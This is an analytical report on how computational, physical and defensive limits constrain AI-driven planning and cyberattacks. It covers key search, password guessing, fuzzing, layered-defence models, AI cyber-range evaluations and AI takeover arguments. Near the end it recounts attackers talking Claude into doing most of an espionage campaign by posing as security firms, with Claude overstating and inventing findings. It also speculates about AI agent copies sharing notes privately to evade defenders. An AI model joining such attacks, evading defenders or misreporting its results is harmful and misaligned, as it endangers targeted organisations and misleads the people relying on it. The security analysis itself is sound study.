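Wolfram combined his version of the physical thesis with a second claim. He argued that some processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can predict their outcome with much less computation than it takes to follow them step by step. A single planet's orbit around a star is reducible, because a formula gives its position a million years from now without computing the years in between. The Game of Life appears to be irreducible in general, since its patterns can carry out any computation.

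The physical Church-Turing thesis implies that a Turing machine can simulate a physical process, but not that the simulation is the fastest way to find the result. Showing that a particular process has no shortcut also requires an assumption about complexity, such as that some problems are inherently serial.

If Wolfram is right that a process is irreducible, a planner may still be able to predict it. Irreducibility limits the number of steps a prediction can save, but each step may take far less time on a computer. If an industrial process changes once a minute, and a computer can simulate each change in a millisecond, it can predict a year of changes in under nine minutes. The planner may also need only an average. It is easy to predict when a kettle will boil, even though nobody can predict where each molecule of water will be.

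Wolfram also thought that computational complexity limits physical systems. If finding a system's lowest-energy state takes exponentially many computational steps, he expected the real system to take exponentially long to reach it. Aaronson asks whether soap bubbles could solve hard optimisation problems faster than computers, since a soap film stretched between pegs tends to form a short network. In practice the network often isn't the shortest possible, so the film doesn't get around this limit.

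### Planning around a hard calculation

Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that computational hardness is a more reliable basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence. Some sceptics of AI takeover apply this idea to plans that depend on predicting the physical world. To design a new material or drug without testing it, an AI has to calculate how the electrons in it behave, and an exact calculation quickly becomes impossible as the number of electrons grows. A water molecule has ten electrons, each with three coordinates. Dividing each coordinate into 100 points gives 100^30, or 10^60, combinations to keep track of.

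Chemists use approximations instead. In the most common one, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, while a more accurate method takes time proportional to the seventh power. For a molecule ten times as large, the first takes 1,000 times as long and the second 10 million times. More intelligence might lead to better approximations, but one that is both accurate and fast may not exist. Quantum computers could also help, since they can simulate the motion of electrons directly.

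The opposing argument is that a planner rarely has to solve the problem as stated. It can make a sample and measure it instead of calculating the result, or choose a goal that is easier to predict. Engineers build bridges from standard steel beams partly because they know how to calculate their strength. Predicting how proteins fold is also very hard in the worst case, but DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well. One likely reason is that evolution favoured proteins that fold reliably, which are easier to predict.

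Suppose one candidate material in 20 works, and a rough simulation raises the planner's success rate to one in four. The planner then needs four experiments on average instead of 20. If each experiment takes a week, the planner succeeds after about a month without making an accurate prediction. Running several experiments at once would be faster.

The sceptics can reply that experiments take time and materials, and that other people may notice them. These drawbacks matter most for a plan that has to be quick and secret and work the first time, so hard calculations restrict such a plan much more than one that allows for a few failed attempts.

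The table lists claims of this kind, along with the thesis each relies on.

| Claim | Thesis it relies on | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI can decide for every program whether it halts | Physical, modest version | Yes, if the thesis is true |
| An AI can't check whether its own programs halt | Physical, modest version | No, it can analyse many particular programs |
| There is a maximum speed of thought | Physical | No, any such limit must come from energy, distance and heat |
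| Human-level intelligence is a turning point | Original | No, the thesis covers only rule-following |
| Exponential methods stay exponential on new hardware | Extended | Yes, with quantum computers as a likely exception for some problems |
| An AI can't solve NP-hard problems | Extended, and P differs from NP | Only for exact answers to large, hard cases |
| AI can't far exceed human ability | Any of the three | No, the same limits apply to people |
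| Nobody can predict an irreducible process before it happens | Physical, and irreducibility | No, the computer's steps may be faster than the process |
| A plan fails if it involves a calculation that is too hard | Extended, and the calculation has no fast method | Only if the planner can't experiment, approximate or choose another goal |

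## Keys, passwords and software flaws as search problems

An encryption key is a string of bits, and an attacker who guesses wrong learns nothing about which bits are wrong. If the key is random and the encryption has no weakness, the attacker can only try one key after another, so the physical limits on hardware directly limit the search. Passwords that people make up and flaws in software have more structure, and a good model of that structure can shorten the search far more than a faster machine can.

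### The energy needed to try every key

Suppose a machine at room temperature tries all 2^128 values of a 128-bit key and erases only one bit per trial. At the Landauer limit, this would take about 10^18 joules, or 270 terawatt-hours. That is a little under 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year, and it would cost $27 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. On average, the attacker would find the key after trying half the values, at half the cost. A large state could afford that, so the Landauer limit alone doesn't protect a 128-bit key.

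Landauer's limit protects a 256-bit key from any machine that erases a bit per trial. At room temperature, trying all 2^256 values would take at least 3.3 × 10^56 joules, and the Sun would need nearly 3 × 10^22 years to give off that much energy.

A real test of a key would also erase far more than one bit. If each trial erased 1,000 bits, the figure assumed for each node in the search of 10^24 nodes, the 128-bit search would use about nine years of the world's electricity, even if every erasure used only the minimum possible energy.

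### The Bitcoin network as a yardstick

Bitcoin miners run the largest exhaustive search in the world, and competition forces them to do it cheaply. Each trial is a *hash*, which is one run of a scrambling function on a new input. *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026) reports that the network performed about 1,035 exahashes, or 1.035 × 10^21 hashes, per second on 21 November 2026. The network's difficulty setting gives a similar figure. The difficulty multiplied by 2^32 is the average number of hashes needed to complete a block, and the network aims to complete one every 600 seconds. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026) reports a difficulty of 134.82 trillion, which works out to 9.7 × 10^20 hashes per second.

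Coin-Turk's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* (2026) reports that the best mining machines use 9 to 12 joules per trillion hashes. The network as a whole averages more because it includes older machines. The table assumes 10^21 trials per second and 10 joules per trillion trials.

| Key length | Time to try every key | Energy on the best mining machines | Landauer limit, one bit per trial |
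|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 72 microseconds | 0.2 kWh | 6 × 10^-11 kWh |
| 80 bits | 20 minutes | 3.4 million kWh | 0.001 kWh |
| 128 bits | 11 billion years | 9 × 10^20 kWh | 2.7 × 10^11 kWh |
| 256 bits | 4 × 10^48 years | 3 × 10^59 kWh | 9 × 10^49 kWh |

The 128-bit search would use about 30 million years of the world's present electricity supply. In one year, the whole network could try every possible key only up to a length of 94 bits, and its chance of finding a particular 128-bit key would be about one in 11 billion.

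Mining machines can't test encryption keys, because their circuits compute only Bitcoin's hash function. An attacker would have to build a similar number of chips designed to test keys. These might be faster, since testing a key for AES, the standard encryption method, takes less work than computing a hash. In a 2022 discussion of whether 128 bits are enough, the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell assumed that AES runs about eight times as fast as SHA-256, the function underlying Bitcoin's hash. An eightfold speedup shortens the search to 1.4 billion years, which is equivalent to making the key three bits shorter.

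Reversible computing could in principle use less energy than the last column of the table shows, but the attacker would still have up to 2^128 keys to try, and reversible machines save energy only by running slowly.

The obstacle to trying every 128-bit key is therefore engineering. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10^40 operations per second. At 1,000 operations per trial, it could try every 128-bit key in 34 seconds. Trying every 256-bit key would take the mass of the Sun, computing at the same rate per kilogram, about 180 years.

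### Doing the search in advance

An attacker who expects many people to encrypt the same known message can do most of the computation before seeing any of their traffic. The simplest way is to encrypt the message under all N keys and store the results in a table. Finding a key then takes a single lookup, but the table has N entries. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) describes a compromise that needs much less memory.

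The attacker encrypts the known message under some starting key and shortens the result to the length of a key. This gives a second key, which the attacker uses to encrypt the same message again, and so on. The attacker stores only the first and last keys of this long chain. To find the key behind an intercepted ciphertext, the attacker shortens the ciphertext in the same way and repeats the steps from there until reaching a stored last key. Recomputing that chain from its first key usually reveals the key that produced the ciphertext.

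Chains that reach the same key are identical from then on, so a table wastes more of its entries as it grows. Hellman avoids this by making many small tables, each with a different rule for shortening. For a million keys, the attacker might make 100 tables, each with 100 chains of 100 steps. This requires 10,000 stored chains and about 10,000 steps per search, instead of a million stored entries or a million steps. For N keys, both memory and time grow as N^(2/3), after a precomputation of about N steps.

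Hellman worked out the cost of attacking DES, the American encryption standard of the time, which used 56-bit keys. A machine costing about $4 million would take a year to do the precomputation, store its tables on 10,000 magnetic tapes, and then find 100 keys a day for roughly $10 each. An exhaustive search cost an estimated $5,000 per key.

For 128-bit keys, Hellman's tables would take up about 200,000 times the storage installed worldwide in 2021, and the precomputation would need 2^128 trials. Theoretical definitions of security can obscure this work. According to *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013), the usual definition considers the best of all possible attack programs within a resource limit. That can include a program with the tables already built in, without counting the work of computing them.

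### Paying for memory and wires

Comparing attacks by their number of steps ignores how much memory they use. Wiener (2003), in *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks*, instead multiplies the number of components in a machine by how long the attack occupies them. Memory counts for the whole attack, even if most of it is idle, and so do the wires that connect it to the processors.

Wiring can take up more of the machine than anything else. If n processors constantly read from random places in n blocks of memory, about n wires must cross a large part of the machine. In a machine of volume V, each of these wires has a length proportional to V^(1/3), so together they fill a volume proportional to n × V^(1/3). Because the machine must have room for them, V must grow at least as fast as n^(3/2). A machine with 100 times as many processors and memory blocks therefore needs 1,000 times as much wiring.

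By this measure, finding a single key with Hellman's method costs no less than exhaustive search, ignoring constant factors, even when the tables already exist. Only a limited number of processors can work on one key at a time, so most of the memory is idle. But for the full cost of one exhaustive search, the machine can find about N^(1/4) keys, or about N^(3/5) with a later improvement. Hellman had similarly noted that his own machine had a low cost per key only if it had enough problems to keep it busy.

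The same accounting raises the estimated resources needed to search from both ends. If someone encrypts a message twice with two independent 56-bit keys, there are 2^112 possible key pairs. An attacker can encrypt the message under every first key, decrypt the ciphertext under every second key, and look for a match, which takes only about 2^57 steps. But half the results must be stored, and Wiener puts the full cost at about 2^75. A method that stores less reduces it to about 2^67. For the search of 10^24 nodes, searching from both ends takes 10^12 steps but has a full cost of about 10^16 by Wiener's formula, which is still a hundred million times less than the exhaustive search.

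Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, agrees that for anyone who can afford enormous storage, parallel computation is much cheaper than random access to that storage. But he warns against assuming that expensive memory makes a system safe, since attackers can redesign their methods to use less memory. In 2000 the cryptographer Robert Silverman, who stressed the cost of memory, predicted that a public effort would factor a 768-bit RSA number around 2019, but one succeeded in 2009.

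### Attacking many keys at once

Bernstein's main argument is that an attacker often doesn't care whose key they find. If 2^40 people (about a trillion) encrypt the same known message under different 128-bit keys, each guess has 2^40 chances to be right, so the attacker needs about 2^88 guesses to find the first key. Replying to Lindell, Bernstein (2022) described a larger attack as feasible, in which 2^98 guesses would break about 1,000 of the trillion keys.

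At the Bitcoin network's rate, 2^88 guesses take less than four days and 2^98 take ten years. The estimate of 11 billion years is therefore right for an attack on one chosen victim, but far too long for an attacker who needs to break only one of the many keys in use under a common standard. Such an attacker needs an enormous number of targets and the same known message from all of them. With 256-bit keys, the first success would still take 2^216 guesses even with a trillion targets.

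### Passwords people choose

Twelve characters chosen at random from the 94 on a keyboard allow 5 × 10^23 passwords, about half as many as there are nodes in the example search. Many people take a word, capitalise it or not, and add a year and a punctuation mark. With 20,000 words, 100 years and 10 marks, there are only 40 million such passwords, although many of them are also 12 characters long. An attacker who knows this habit can reduce the search by a factor of about 10^16, which is more than any plausible improvement in hardware could speed it up.

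Suppose a model of how people choose passwords gives the correct one a probability p. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/p passwords can be at least that likely. An attacker who guesses passwords from most to least likely will therefore find the right one within 1/p guesses. A better model, perhaps one trained on the owner's other writing, raises p and shortens the search. If the password is random, every possibility is equally likely and no order of guessing is better than another, so a superintelligent attacker has no advantage over a simple counting program.

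Services can also make each guess slower. Many store passwords only after passing them through a deliberately slow function, along with a random value that differs for each user. The random value makes precomputed tables useless, because the attacker would need a new table for each user. If the function takes a tenth of a second, 40 million guesses take one processor 46 days, or a thousand processors just over an hour. The delay protects a randomly chosen password much better. Six words drawn at random from a list of 7,776 give 2 × 10^23 possibilities, and a billion processors would need about 700,000 years to try them all, even if the attacker had the list.

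### The cost of finding software flaws

Searching for software flaws is more like guessing passwords than searching for keys, because some flaws are much easier to find than others. The oldest automatic method is *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find any that crash it. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) dates the method to 1990 and cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

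In 2020 Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found that twice as many machines can find the same flaws twice as fast, but that finding linearly more new flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. To see why, suppose a program has ten flaws that each take about a million random inputs to trigger, ten more that each take about ten million, and so on. Every tenfold increase in testing then finds about ten more flaws. Depth in an exhaustive search grows with speed in the same way, by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase.

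*UltraFuzz* (2020) questions the rule. In its experiments, machines that shared their work could speed up testing by a factor greater than the number of machines, even after accounting for communication overhead. As with the communicating agents on ARC-AGI-3, such a gain mostly shows that the machines working alone used a worse method. Sharing makes each test more useful but doesn't change how rare the flaws are.

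More recent figures still show diminishing returns. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several strategies for deciding how many extra fuzzing sessions to run. One found 209 vulnerabilities in 35,925 sessions, or about 172 sessions for each. The strategy with the highest success rate often ran more sessions. It raised that rate from 2.32% to 2.78% but used 680 sessions per vulnerability, compared with 92 for the strategy that needed the fewest.

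AI could change the curve by being faster or by looking in different places. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the rate of discovery as C/t^α, where t is time spent. C is larger for more productive testers, and α is smaller for more creative ones, who keep finding flaws after the easy ones are gone. If α is 1, the total found grows with the logarithm of time, as in Böhme and Falk's rule. If α is 0.8, working ten times as fast finds only 1.6 times as many flaws in the same period, and a thousand times the effort finds 4 times as many. If α is 0.5, a thousand times the effort finds 32 times as many. The paper concludes that creative systems would keep finding flaws instead of exhausting them, leaving defenders more to manage and attackers more to exploit.

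A language model can be creative in this sense because it reads the code. Suppose an input reaches a flaw only if it passes a check for one particular 32-bit number. A tester who chooses inputs at random would pass the check about once in 4.3 billion tries, and would need about 2 × 10^19 tries to pass two such checks in a row. A model that sees both numbers in the code can pass both checks on its first attempt.

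In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 that they hadn't, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The systems combined language models with older tools such as fuzzers. They were cheap compared with an expert's time, but an average at one budget doesn't show how fast the returns diminish. To learn whether AI has lowered α or only raised C, testers would have to give the same system ten and a hundred times the budget on the same software and count the new flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that have survived years of testing.

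### Proving that there is nothing to find

Testing can show only that nobody has found a flaw yet. *Formal verification* uses a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. If the specification rules out a kind of flaw, the program has no such flaws for an attacker to find, however fast the search. These proofs have taken a lot of work. The first complete proof for the operating-system kernel seL4, finished in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took some 20 person-years. AI may reduce this work considerably, because finding a proof is also a search with a reliable checker.

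In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists verified software, random passwords, bandwidth and storage among the hard limits that even an AI far beyond human experts would face. He points out that a proof about software assumes, for example, that the hardware is reliable, and the other limits also depend on assumptions.

| Limit | What it rules out | What it assumes | How the assumption can fail |
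|---|---|---|---|
| Random password | Finding it with fewer guesses than chance allows | The choice was random and the password is secret | The generator is faulty, or the owner reveals the password |
| Bandwidth | Taking more than 11 terabytes a day over a one-gigabit line | The attacker has only this line and needs all the data | The attacker selects the few files that matter |
| Storage | Keeping more data than the memory can hold | The attacker has no other memory | The attacker sends the data elsewhere |
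| Verified software | Any input that breaks the proven property | The hardware works and the specification covers what matters | The hardware fails, or the attack uses something outside the specification |

Lohn thinks an advanced AI is unlikely to break such limits and more likely to find unexpected ways to invalidate the assumptions behind them. People have already done this without AI. In 2018, researchers showed that processors, by guessing ahead to save time, could leak secrets from programs that contained no mistakes. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty change to the Debian operating system left its key generator with only about 32,000 possible keys of each type and size, few enough for a laptop to try them all, even though the keys were as long as before.

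Lohn notes that experts believe most of the encryption in use is hard to break, but nobody has proved it, so a sufficiently intelligent AI might find a shortcut. The 11-billion-year figure holds only if no such shortcut exists for AES. The one-time pad is provably secure against any amount of computation, but it needs a random key as long as all the messages it protects, which makes it impractical for most uses.

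An attacker also rarely has to break the encryption. The computer that uses a key must keep it in memory, and a flaw in any program with access to that memory may expose it. Getting the key then takes as much work as finding the flaw, however long the key is.

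## Speed and scale in attacks on live networks

Exploiting a flaw in one program rarely gives an attacker what they want. They usually have to get past several defences to reach another machine, on a network that other people own and watch. These steps run at the speed of the defender's equipment, and each one gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

### What a faster attacker still has to wait for

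Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second. If 10,000 kilometres of fibre separate the attacker from the target, a message takes 0.05 seconds to arrive and the reply takes another 0.05 seconds. An attack that needs 1,000 exchanges, each depending on the last reply, therefore takes at least 100 seconds. A faster computer wouldn't reduce this delay, but running the attack from a rented machine 100 kilometres from the target would cut it to one second.

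Bandwidth also sets a minimum time for copying data. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it over a line that carries one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or over two hours. An attacker can shorten this time by taking fewer files, but not by moving closer to the target.

People and rules usually cause longer waits. Lohn (2025) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that attackers already automate many steps, which leaves little for AI to speed up. Programs already scan networks, disks encrypt at the same speed whoever gives the command, and a fraudulent email has no effect until somebody reads it. Defenders can also add delays by slowing transfers, asking a person to approve risky actions, or locking an account after several wrong passwords. With a stolen password file, a thousand processors can try the 40 million likely passwords from the earlier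 example in just over an hour, but trying the same list on a live login page that accepts ten guesses an hour would take over 450 years.

Attackers often slow themselves down because a burst of activity can trigger an alert. Suppose an intrusion takes one day of thinking and six days of waiting for people or limiting activity to avoid detection. By Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast thinking would only shorten it from seven days to six.

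An attacker can still use extra computing power to run many intrusions at once. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* warns that this may not produce many more successful attacks, because the steps that nobody has automated become the bottleneck. A criminal group that steals ten times as many passwords, for example, may not have enough skilled people to use them.

### Layers against numbers

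Lohn's model asks how many extra defences it takes to offset a larger number of attacks. Suppose a network has n defences, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n. If there are N independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

When the breach probability L is small, it is close to N × p^n, so the number of attempts N needed to reach it is about L/p^n.

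In Lohn's example, each defence fails 43% of the time. With ten defences, about one attempt in 4,600 succeeds, so the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is roughly one in a thousand. Each further defence multiplies the number of attempts needed for the same chance of success by 1/0.43, or about 2.3. About 17 more defences therefore offset a millionfold rise in attempts. Getting past defences by trial and error is like an exhaustive search with a branching factor of 1/p, where p is the chance that a defence fails. In such a search, a millionfold speedup adds only a fixed number of levels.

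The number of extra defences needed to offset more attempts depends heavily on how often each defence fails. If each fails 10% of the time, six more offset a millionfold increase in attempts, but if each fails 80% of the time, it takes 62. A more skilful attacker, who makes each defence more likely to fail, can therefore achieve as much as a great many ordinary ones. With 27 defences, raising the probability that each fails from 0.43 to 0.6 helps the attacker as much as making 8,000 times as many attempts, and the defenders would need 45 defences in total to restore the original risk. Few organisations could keep adding defences, because they cost money and get in the way of people's work.

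### Speed compared with detection

Layers can also delay an intruder until someone notices. In this version of the model, every defence breaks after a time τ, and the defenders discover intruders at a constant rate λ. The chance of getting past n defences unnoticed is e^(−λτn), where λτ is the time needed to break one defence divided by the average time needed to discover the intruder.

The table shows a network with ten defences. At first, the attacker needs an hour to break each one and the defenders need an hour on average to notice.

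| Change | λτ | Chance of an unnoticed breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 1 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Attacker ten times as fast | 0.1 | 37% |
| Both sides ten times as fast | 1 | 1 in 22,000 per attempt |

If only the attacker becomes ten times as fast, the defenders need 100 layers instead of ten to get back to the original risk. If both sides become ten times as fast, each attempt is as likely to fail as before. The attacker can fit ten times as many attempts into a month, but two or three more layers offset this. The ratio of the two speeds therefore matters much more than either speed alone.

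In *Defense in Depth*, Lohn (2019) considers defenders who keep finding and repairing broken defences and can work on several at once. If an attacker breaks one defence every hour and each takes ten hours to discover and repair, about ten are down at any moment. An eleventh is then enough to keep the attacker out, even though the defenders work more slowly. But the number of defences needed grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so defenders would need about a thousand against a hundred such attackers. Lohn considers this strategy untenable for organisations that face many threats, unless they can greatly slow attackers and repair defences quickly.

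### Attackers who learn

An attacker who remembers how to get past a defence has to break it only once. If a defence fails with probability p, it stops (1 − p)/p attempts on average before one succeeds. Breaking n defences one after another therefore takes about n(1 − p)/p failed attempts, or 36 for 27 defences at p = 0.43. An attacker who remembered nothing would have to get past all 27 in a single attempt, and eight million attempts would give a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach.

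Defenders then have to rely on detection, because extra layers no longer keep a patient attacker out. The layers only force the attacker to make more attempts, which helps if the defenders might notice them. Lohn assumes that defenders notice each failed attempt with probability d, and that once they notice one, they remove the attacker and repair everything. The estimated chance that one attacker gets through is then (1 − d)^(n(1−p)/p), where n is the number of layers and p is the chance that an attempt on a layer succeeds.

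Lohn applies this to 100,000 attackers who learn separately. There are 15 defences, each takes 20 attempts on average to break, and the defenders notice 5% of attempts. An attacker therefore fails 19 times per defence, or 285 times in total, and the chance that none of these failures is noticed is 0.95^285, or about 4.5 × 10^-7. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is 4.4%.

This estimate is far too low because it assumes that every attacker fails exactly 285 times. Some fail far fewer times, and they are the most likely to go unnoticed. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the defence (p) and about a 5% chance of alerting the defenders (d), so the chance of breaking a defence before anyone notices is p/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)), or 51%. About one attacker in 22,000 gets past all 15 defences. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance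 of at least one breach is 99%.

| Case | Breach probability, Lohn's formula | Breach probability, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 defences | 2 × 10^-8 | 0.02% |
| 40 attempts per defence | 9 × 10^-9 | 0.9% |
| 10% detection | 9 × 10^-9 | 1.2% |
| 200,000 attackers | 8.6% | over 99.9% |

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction, but the margin of safety is much smaller than under the original formula. Doubling the detection rate still helps the defenders far more than doubling the number of attackers helps the attacking side, and 22 defences instead of 15 would bring the risk below 5%.

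The model also assumes that attackers don't tell each other what they learn, since defenders might overhear. But copies of one AI agent could share notes privately, as the cooperating agents on ARC-AGI-3 did. Removing one copy would then achieve little unless the defenders also repaired whatever it had broken. On the other hand, a repair prompted by one attacker can stop many others, which the model leaves out.

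The risk of exposing a method also discourages attackers from making many attempts. According to the Golden Gate Institute, ransomware attacks surge when a cheap new method appears and subside within a couple of weeks, once criminals have run out of vulnerable victims. An attacker with more capacity may therefore do better by attacking more organisations than by repeatedly attacking the same one. Spreading attacks out works less well if organisations share information about the attacks they detect.

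### Defences that fail together

The calculation for layered defences also assumes that they fail independently. In practice, several may run on the same operating system, come from the same supplier or trust the same administrator's account. Lohn's 2019 paper allows for this with a dependence factor, f. The first defence fails with probability p, but each later one fails with probability f × p if those before it have failed.

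At p = 0.43, offsetting a millionfold rise in attempts takes about 17 more defences if f is 1, 32 if f is 1.5, and 92 if f is 2. If f reaches 2.3, every defence fails whenever the first one does, so adding more doesn't help. A single account that can switch off all the defences has the same effect. If an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over that account, no number of defences can reduce the risk below one in a thousand.

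Copies of a computer worm all use the same method, so a defence that stops one stops them all. Lohn (2019) found that similarity among attackers helps defenders more than similarity among defences hurts them. AI agents could weaken this advantage by varying their methods, but copies of one model may share its blind spots. If they do, a million copies would be less effective than a million independent attackers, though nobody has measured by how much.

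### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI agents get in attacking them without human help. The attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused data from the test, group the steps into nine milestones and describe the attacker's goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database.

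AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole path, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the path in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

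OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later figures. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 1 of 10. That is the lowest of these scores, but Moonshot has released the model's weights, so other people can run it on their own machines.

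Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Small gains in reliability at each step also make a large difference over 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that completed the path 30% of the time would get each step right 96.3% of the time, and raising this to 98.4% would double its completion rate to 60%.

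Larger token budgets helped too. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have kept improving with more. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time. Without this cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle.

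More computation improves results in these tests partly because mistakes have so few consequences. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and an AI model isn't penalized for setting off an alert. In Lohn's model, this corresponds to a detection rate of zero, so an attacker who learns will eventually get past any number of layers. The AI model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain first.

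### A harder network

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a better-protected network whose designers had not planted a route for an attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

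Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

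At these speeds, distance adds little delay. A thousand exchanges over 10,000 kilometres would take 100 seconds, about 0.2% of GPT-6.2 Astra's median time. The models could therefore become hundreds of times faster before cable length became their main source of delay.

The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. The delay model gives a rough idea of what a security team might have changed. If defenders took a day on average to discover an intruder, an intrusion as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run would have a 17% chance of going unnoticed. The chance would be 53% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 80% for its fastest run. If defenders took only an hour on average, the chance would be about 0.5% even for the fastest run. These figures assume that the intruder is equally visible throughout, but a model may spend much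 of its time analysing data where the defenders can't see it.

Other features of the test also made the attack easier. Help Net Security reports that AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, and that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. But better supporting software, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described its findings as a lower bound.

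The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's design. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

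### Speed and errors in real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says it confirmed a handful of break-ins. The attackers persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, and Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

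People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, the AI spent two to six hours extracting information from a database, and human review took five to twenty minutes. Even if the AI had finished its part instantly, reviews of the same length would have limited these stages to roughly 20 to 30 times their actual speed. Any time spent waiting for a reviewer would lower that limit.

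The AI's request rates, which the report calls physically impossible, can only have been impossible for a person. Anthropic first said in its online summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which ordinary scanning software can easily match. Unlike that software, the AI also decided what to do with the results, across several targets at once, which had previously taken teams of skilled people.

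Errors slowed the attackers somewhat. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Its reports included login details that didn't work and publicly available information described as secret. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The later network tests suggest that models newer than those used in the 2025 attacks make fewer errors that stop an attack, at least when success is easy to check. A model can test a password immediately, but a person may still have to judge whether a stolen document is valuable.

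The account comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the attackers did with its model, Claude. It doesn't show how long the whole operation took or how often the targets' own defences stopped the attackers. Anthropic detected the campaign through activity on its service and banned the attackers' accounts over the next ten days. An attacker who runs an open model on their own machines avoids that kind of detection, so the target has to detect the attack itself.

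The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Cheap, persistent attacks are most dangerous to organisations that have few layers of defence and are slow to make repairs. The NCSC now advises fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.
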